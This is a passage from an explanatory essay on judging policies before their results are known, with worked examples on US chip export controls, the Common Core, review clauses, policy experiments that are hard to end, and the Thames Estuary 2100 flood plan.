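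More importantly, opponents of the controls also expect a shortage at this stage. They argue that Chinese companies turn to Huawei because they can't get enough Nvidia chips, and that Huawei needs years to build factories and improve its designs. If a shortage in 2026 was 95% likely under both the supporters' and the opponents' accounts, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Like the good early news about the reading reform, the shortage is evidence against "no effect" but doesn't help us choose between the other hypotheses.

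News of Chinese progress has the same weakness. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is the first step in the opponents' account, and it is more than symbolic because a leading developer has adapted its software to Huawei's chips and published the code, which makes it easier for other companies to switch.

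But supporters would also expect DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips if it can't get enough of Nvidia's. Running a finished model is also easier than training a new one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. The word "substantial" doesn't specify an amount, either. The news slightly favours the opponents' claim about Chinese industry, but it provides almost no evidence about whether that industry will make up for the lost imports.

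The quality of Chinese models is a worse indicator than either. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. That gap could be small even if the controls matter, because a company can also narrow it by improving its algorithms, learning from published research or training on the answers of American models. A developer with few chips may build a good model and still be unable to run it for hundreds of millions of people. The controls could therefore have a large effect on computing power and a small one on the best model's test scores.

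At the end of 2026, the evidence indicates that China has much less computing power at its largest sites than the United States has, that chips are the main reason, and that Chinese developers are moving some of their work to Huawei. All of this was likely under both long-run claims. Nobody has yet shown how much the controls have enlarged or shrunk the Chinese chip industry.

### Dated questions that would separate them

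The two sides should disagree more about the next few years than they did about the first four. The table gives four questions that would help, with illustrative thresholds:

| Question | Date | If China stays far behind | If its industry catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI computing power do Chinese companies make in a year, compared with Nvidia? | End of 2028 | Below 10% | Above 30% |
| Has a leading Chinese developer trained its best model entirely on Chinese chips? | End of 2028 | Probably not | Probably |
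| Do Chinese factories mass-produce chips with Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet machines? | End of 2030 | No | Yes, or close |
| What share of the AI chips sold outside China and the United States is Chinese? | End of 2030 | Below 2% | Above 15% |

The first question is the most useful because production is one of the two parts of China's total supply. Production has to be measured in computing power rather than the number of chips, since a factory can make more chips by making worse ones. The total also has to include only chips made in China. In 2024, the research company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a part that TSMC had made, despite the ban.

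For the third question, there are already dates to check against. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine. The Chinese government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If factories are using such machines in volume by 2030, the ban on machines will have lost much of its effect. If the project is still at the prototype stage then, the opponents' account will be much harder to believe.

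Sales abroad are a good test because Beijing can't order foreign customers to buy from Huawei. Huawei could gain the whole market in China with poor chips if nobody there were allowed to buy anything else. A data centre in Malaysia or Brazil that could have bought from Nvidia would choose Huawei only if its chips were good enough for the price.

The answers to these questions would show whether China is catching up, but not whether the controls caused it to. To test that, researchers need a comparison like the one between British companies with more and less exposure to the EU. They could compare the kinds of chipmaking machine that the United States restricted in 2022 with the kinds it didn't. If Chinese suppliers gained customers much faster for the restricted kinds than for the others, and had not been doing so before 2022, the controls probably sped up their progress. The comparison would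 be imperfect, because Beijing may have given most of its subsidies for making the machines that China could no longer buy. But if the subsidies were a response to the controls, they would be part of the controls' effect.

Even with better data, supporters and opponents would disagree about which years matter. Some supporters believe that AI will change the balance of power within a few years. They would count the controls as a success if China was short of chips until 2030, even if it caught up completely by 2035. An opponent who cares about which country dominates the chip industry in the 2040s would call the same outcome a failure. Each side needs to say which year it means before anyone can tell whether its claim has come true.

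## When is "too early to tell" a fair answer?

In September 2013, Bill Gates said "we won't know for probably a decade" whether the billions of dollars his foundation had put into school reform had worked (eSchool News, 2013). Gates at least named a period, which ended in 2023. Someone who says "too early to tell" without naming one can repeat it every year, and no result will ever count against the policy.

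People sometimes give up on policies too soon, though. Morgan Polikoff, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, describes an earlier Gates Foundation programme for small schools in Education Next's *Is Common Core Working?* (2017). Early reviewers, who relied on test scores, called it a flop. Later, more rigorous studies found that it had raised graduation and college enrolment, but by then the foundation had scrapped it.

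### Telling patience from excuse

A fair request for more time meets four conditions:

1. The waiting time follows from the way the policy's supporters expect it to work.
2. They fix the review date, and some earlier milestones, before any results come in.
3. They say which results would count against the policy.
4. If they move the date, they give a reason they did not have when they set it.

Even a very long wait can meet these conditions. A vaccine given to teenagers against a virus that causes cancer in middle age cannot reduce cancer deaths for decades. But it should reduce infections within a few years, and if it doesn't, people can tell it isn't working without waiting for the cancer figures.

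The fourth condition matters because a missed date is evidence against the policy. Suppose a supporter gives her reform a 50% chance of working. If it works, she expects an 80% chance of a visible gain by year five and a 95% chance by year seven. Assume for simplicity that a useless reform never appears to produce a gain. If no gain has appeared by year five, the chance that the reform works falls to 0.10/0.60, or 17%, and if none has appeared by year seven, it falls to 0.025/0.525, or 5%. To stay at 50%, she has to decide that gains take longer than she first thought, and if her only reason is that none have appeared, she is changing her forecast to fit the result.

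But if the new textbooks had reached schools two years late, she could fairly start counting two years later. Then, if year seven still showed no effect, the chance would be 17% rather than 5%. The delay would be a fair reason to wait because anyone can check when the textbooks arrived without looking at the test scores.

### The Common Core

Around 2010, 46 of the 50 American states adopted the Common Core, shared standards for what pupils should learn in mathematics and English in each grade. Researchers have mostly judged it by the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in every state.

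At first, both sides of the Common Core debate had a plausible account of when the standards would affect achievement. Tom Loveless, who studied the standards for the Brookings Institution, found small gains in the early NAEP results and warned that they "may be as good as it gets". Supporters hoped for larger gains once teachers had learned to use the standards. In Education Next's *Has Common Core Influenced Instruction?*, Loveless called that reasonable but thought it equally reasonable that any benefit had already come, because changes in teaching often fade after a year or two. Polikoff argued for patience in 2017, which he counted as the standards' sixth year.

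Two years later Mengli Song and her colleagues at the American Institutes for Research published the most thorough study up to then. They reasoned that the Common Core would bring the most change to states with weak old standards, so they compared those states with states whose old standards had been strong. By 2017 the first group had lost ground in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, according to Chalkbeat's *Nearly a decade later, did the Common Core work?* (2019). A second comparison, based on how closely the old mathematics standards resembled the Common Core, found no significant effects. All the estimates were negative, between 1.5 and 4 points on the NAEP scale, as Loveless reports in Education Next's *Common Core Has Not Worked*. John Young, who worked for a group that supports the Common Core, told Chalkbeat that "maybe it's a little too early to really know", because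 teachers were still changing and improving.

Whether seven years was too early depends on how the standards were meant to help. If the benefit builds up with years of teaching, it matters how long the tested students had been taught under the standards. The states with the most ambitious timetables planned to have the standards fully in classrooms by the summer of 2013. In those states, a fourth-grader who took the test in 2017 had spent nearly all her school years under the new standards, but an eighth-grader had spent only about half of hers. Young's answer was therefore reasonable for eighth-grade mathematics but weaker for fourth-grade reading.

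Young also suggested that upheaval during the change had caused some of the losses. Textbooks came late in New York City, teachers in Massachusetts complained of poor training, and many states introduced new teacher evaluations at the same time. Some development specialists call a dip before an improvement a J-curve, and the Developmental Leadership Program's *Overcoming Premature Evaluation* (2016) warns that funders may close a good programme during the dip. But if upheaval was the cause, the losses should have shrunk as teachers settled in. Song found that they were still growing in 2017, and she could not explain why. A J-curve, like Woolcock's acorn, is a fair defence only if supporters said beforehand how long the dip would last.

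Song's results do not prove that the Common Core did harm. Her team compared adopting states with one another, so it would have missed any effect that all of those states shared. The team had no states without such standards to use for comparison, because every state adopted some version of college- and career-ready standards between 2007 and 2015, as Song, Yang and Garet note in *Longitudinal Outcomes Study*. Joshua Bleiberg, then a doctoral student at Vanderbilt University, found small gains, but his data stopped in 2013 and he left out states that later dropped the standards.

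Polikoff told Chalkbeat that the question of whether the Common Core had worked was "more or less impossible to answer". If he is right, "too early to tell" was the wrong defence. Waiting is useful only if we can learn more from later data, and more years of scores cannot provide the missing comparison group.

In 2020 Loveless asked how many more years had to pass before leaders conceded failure. The following year, when national scores were falling, Polikoff wrote in Eduwonk (2021) that he would reserve judgement on whether the standards were to blame until another round of state NAEP results came out. Naming the next dataset is much better than asking for more time without saying what evidence to wait for. But the pandemic had already closed schools across the country, so it was hard to separate its effects from those of the standards in the 2022 results.

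The Common Core's supporters at least partly met the first condition, because they had a plausible account of why gains would take time. They did much worse on the second and third. Polikoff himself wrote in 2017 that it was not obvious when to evaluate the standards or by which outcomes. That uncertainty was a good reason to distrust early verdicts, but it also reflected poor planning, since states could have settled both points in 2010.

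### Building the evaluation into the policy

The federal government began funding the research centre behind Song's study in July 2015, when the last states were adopting their new standards and it was too late to arrange a better comparison. In *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues (2025) advise governments to plan an evaluation before a programme starts, while they can still choose who gets the programme first and what data to collect.

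The usual objection to a lottery is that it denies some people a programme that might help them. Jacobzone and colleagues reply that nobody knows yet whether the programme helps, and that a government can use a waiting list or a staggered roll-out so that the losers get it later. Few governments can start everywhere at once anyway, and choosing by lottery which places go first takes little extra effort and produces a fair comparison.

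But a delay can ruin the long-term comparison. Suppose a government gives a new tax credit to half the country's towns in 2027 and to the rest in 2029. By 2051, the two groups of towns will differ only in that the first had the credit for two more years. The reading reform avoids this problem because it serves only six-year-olds. If the 200 schools that lost the lottery get the lessons in 2029, their pupils who were six in 2027 will be eight by then and will never receive them. The ministry can keep its promise to those schools and still compare the two groups' earnings in 2051.

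Following people for that long need not cost much. Sanders and Ellingwood (2025) write in *We must overcome short termism in our approach to evidence-based policy* that trials rarely collect outcomes more than a year after people start a programme. They compare neglecting government records to leaving dollar bills on the pavement. Tax records revealed the late gains from Moving to Opportunity, and school and hospital records did the same for Sure Start. For the reading reform, the ministry would need a secure list of about 12,000 pupils and legal permission to link it to exam, health and tax data. It should arrange both in 2027, because tracing the pupils twenty years later would be far harder.

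Officials often complain that randomised trials take too long. In the World Bank's *Responses to the policymaker complaint that "randomized experiments take too much time"*, the economist David McKenzie asks, "Too much time compared to what?" Setting up a random selection may add a few months, but most of the delay comes from getting a large project running and waiting for its effects. A weaker method of evaluation doesn't make those effects appear sooner. A study of a past programme can be quicker, but only if good data exist, and its results come too late to improve that programme.

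Polikoff suggested that legislators write enough time into a law for its effects to appear, and fund both short-term and long-term evaluations. A review clause of this kind protects a policy from an early verdict, and it can also set a limit on patience. For the reading reform, it might look like this:

| Year | What the ministry measures | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The gap in reading scores at age eight | If the whole 95% confidence interval is below five points, the lessons end. Otherwise the schools that lost the lottery get them too. |
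| 2037 | The gap in exam results at sixteen | If the interval rules out a gain worth the cost, the lessons end, unless another benefit that supporters named in 2027 has appeared. |
| 2051 | The gap in earnings at 30 | The ministry checks the original claim of a 3% gain. |

The five-point threshold comes from the supporters' own account, in which earnings rise only if pupils are at least that far ahead at age eight. Fixing the dates also prevents either side from checking the scores every few months until a chance result supports its view.

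### Why policy experiments are hard to end

A review clause is useful only if politicians act on the review. The economist Scott Wallsten doubts that they usually will, because a policy gains supporters faster than it produces evidence. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, he argues that companies begin to invest under the new rules within months and officials build routines around them, but useful data take years. By the time anyone can tell whether the experiment has worked, an organised group stands to lose from ending it, so people debate compensation and redesign instead.

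Wallsten adds that politicians tend to call a policy an experiment when opponents could block a permanent version. The label lets people with incompatible aims vote for the same policy without ever agreeing on what success would look like.

Wallsten's main example is a band of American radio spectrum that the military used and wireless companies wanted. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let them share it, giving the military first priority, followed by companies that had bought priority licences, then everyone else. In 2014 Commissioner Michael O'Rielly called the scheme "one big experiment" that the FCC could alter if it disappointed. In 2018 the FCC made the licences longer and the areas they covered larger. Wallsten regards these changes as a renegotiation between interest groups, because no experimental finding had prompted them.

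More than a decade of use has shown that sharing works technically and causes little interference, but not whether the spectrum would be worth more under different rules, which was the original dispute. At a panel in February 2026, people on different sides still disagreed about how to measure success, while companies that had invested under the existing rules were warning the FCC not to change them.

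Some experiments do end, as Wallsten acknowledges. Texas closed a pilot scheme for patients with two kinds of public health insurance at the end of 2025. The US patent office let a pilot programme expire in December 2024, after extending it repeatedly since 2013. Neither case gives much reason to hope that evidence will decide whether an experiment continues. The patent office cited the difficulty of recovering its costs, and Texas was able to move the scheme's members to other arrangements.

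The small-schools programme and Sure Start are harder to explain with Wallsten's argument. Both had many beneficiaries, yet both lost most or all of their funding before the most favourable evidence arrived. Wallsten offers a mechanism and one detailed case, which he chose because it illustrates the mechanism clearly. Without a count of policy experiments and how they ended, we can't say whether governments more often keep bad policies too long or drop good ones too early.

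His practical advice is sound in either case. Before a policy starts, its designers should settle the decision rule, how the policy would be wound down and who bears the burden of proof. If a programme continues unless someone proves that it has failed, it will nearly always continue. A sunset clause, which ends the programme on a set date unless legislators renew it, puts the burden on its supporters. Wallsten warns that such promises are hard to make credible, because the people who needed to call the policy an "experiment" to reach a deal would also have to agree on what counts as failure. A phased roll-out may even add to the pressure to keep the programme, since the schools on the waiting list also want it to survive.

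### Deciding while the answer is missing

When a government has to decide before any review date, it can compare the harm of waiting with the harm of a mistake it can't undo.

Imagine a town that could build a flood barrier for £100 million. There is an even chance that the sea will rise quickly, in which case the barrier would prevent £180 million of damage, or slowly, in which case it would prevent only £40 million. If the town builds now, it can expect a net gain of

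$$0.5 \times 180 + 0.5 \times 40 - 100 = 10,$$

or £10 million. Suppose instead that it waits ten years, learns how fast the sea is rising, and builds only if the rise is quick. In that case, the delay lets through £20 million of damage that the barrier would have prevented. The expected gain is

$$0.5 \times (180 - 20 - 100) = 30.$$

Building the barrier now is worthwhile, but waiting is better by £20 million because it avoids building one the town would regret. That advantage disappears if the delay would allow £60 million of damage instead of £20 million.

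Waiting makes sense in this example mainly because the town learns something during the ten years and can't get its money back once it has built. If it learned nothing from the measurements, it would face the same gamble ten years later and would have suffered the floods in the meantime. If it could sell an unwanted barrier for what it had paid, it could build at once without risking the money.

Closing a social programme may be hard to undo. A council that shuts a children's centre sells the building and loses the staff, so reopening it later may cost much more than another two years of funding. This is a good argument for keeping a doubtful programme going until a scheduled review, provided the review is due to produce an informative result.

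Continuing a policy while waiting for results also has drawbacks. Loveless points to the money and training time that schools spent on the Common Core, and to *Math in Focus*, a textbook series based on Singapore's mathematics standards. Three rigorous studies with about 3,000 children found that the series produced impressive gains, but an organisation that reviews textbooks for their fit with the Common Core gave it a failing grade, partly because it introduced topics too early. Pupils may also have lost out in other subjects. Arold and Shakeel (2021), in *The Unintended Effects of the Common Core State Standards on Non-Targeted Subjects*, found lower achievement in subjects that the standards did not cover, especially among underprivileged pupils. Someone who asks for three more years should take such losses into account.

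### A plan with triggers

A government can also decide in stages by agreeing now which measurements will make it change course. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has done this for London and the Thames estuary. About 1.4 million people there depend on 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and on the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that the agency closes against very high tides. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise this century, and walls built for the worst case would be expensive, ugly and perhaps unnecessary.

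The agency's plan, Thames Estuary 2100, dates from 2012. It fixes how high the defences must be at each stage and leaves the dates open to revision. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists the ten indicators the agency tracks, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the operation of the Barrier, and the number of people and properties at risk. The agency checks the indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. A summary of the 15-year monitoring review appeared in August 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023).

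One important trigger is a limit of 50 Barrier closures a year on average, beyond which engineers would have too little time to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the Barrier open on more tides, so those walls have to be ready by the date when closures are forecast to reach the limit.

The agency did not wait for the closures themselves to rise. They vary so much from year to year (there were 50 in 2013–14 but more than ten in only two other years up to 2020) that the ten-year review found no statistically significant increase. The sea gave an earlier warning. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, it had risen by about 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911 but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe how their team then simulated many possible combinations of sea level, tidal cycles and storm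 surges, and counted the closures in each. The results led the agency to bring one deadline forward by 15 years, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out along with the other changes:

| Step | 2012 plan | After the ten-year review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
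| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency revised the dates properly, by publishing its new projections and explaining how they changed the forecast of closures. The new dates were also less convenient for the people who had to meet them, so it is hard to suspect that the change was an excuse.

The review also kept more options open. The 2012 plan had favoured either upgrading the Barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. When the agency recalculated the costs and benefits, four options came out very close, so it decided to rule none of them out before choosing, which it now has to do by 2040. But until it chooses, the agency needs rights to land for all four, in an area where demand for land is very high, as the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*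 explains.

The agency has an easier task than an education ministry. It already knows that a higher wall holds back a higher tide, so its reviews are mostly about when to build. A ministry also has to find out whether its lessons work at all, so its list of triggers has to include one for stopping them.

Even a good plan can set a trigger too late. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that senior agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because heavier use was wearing it out. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some officials also doubted whether the agency could raise the upstream walls as planned, because so many landowners would have to take part.

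The latest safe date for a decision is the date when the old defence stops being good enough, minus the time it takes to build the new one. If the old defence is good enough until 2070 and the new one takes 30 years to build, the latest date is 2040, which is the deadline in the plan. If London needs the new barrier by 2055, the latest date was 2025. When a remedy takes decades, the trigger for a decision has to allow for forecast errors as well as building time, even if that means deciding before the evidence is complete.
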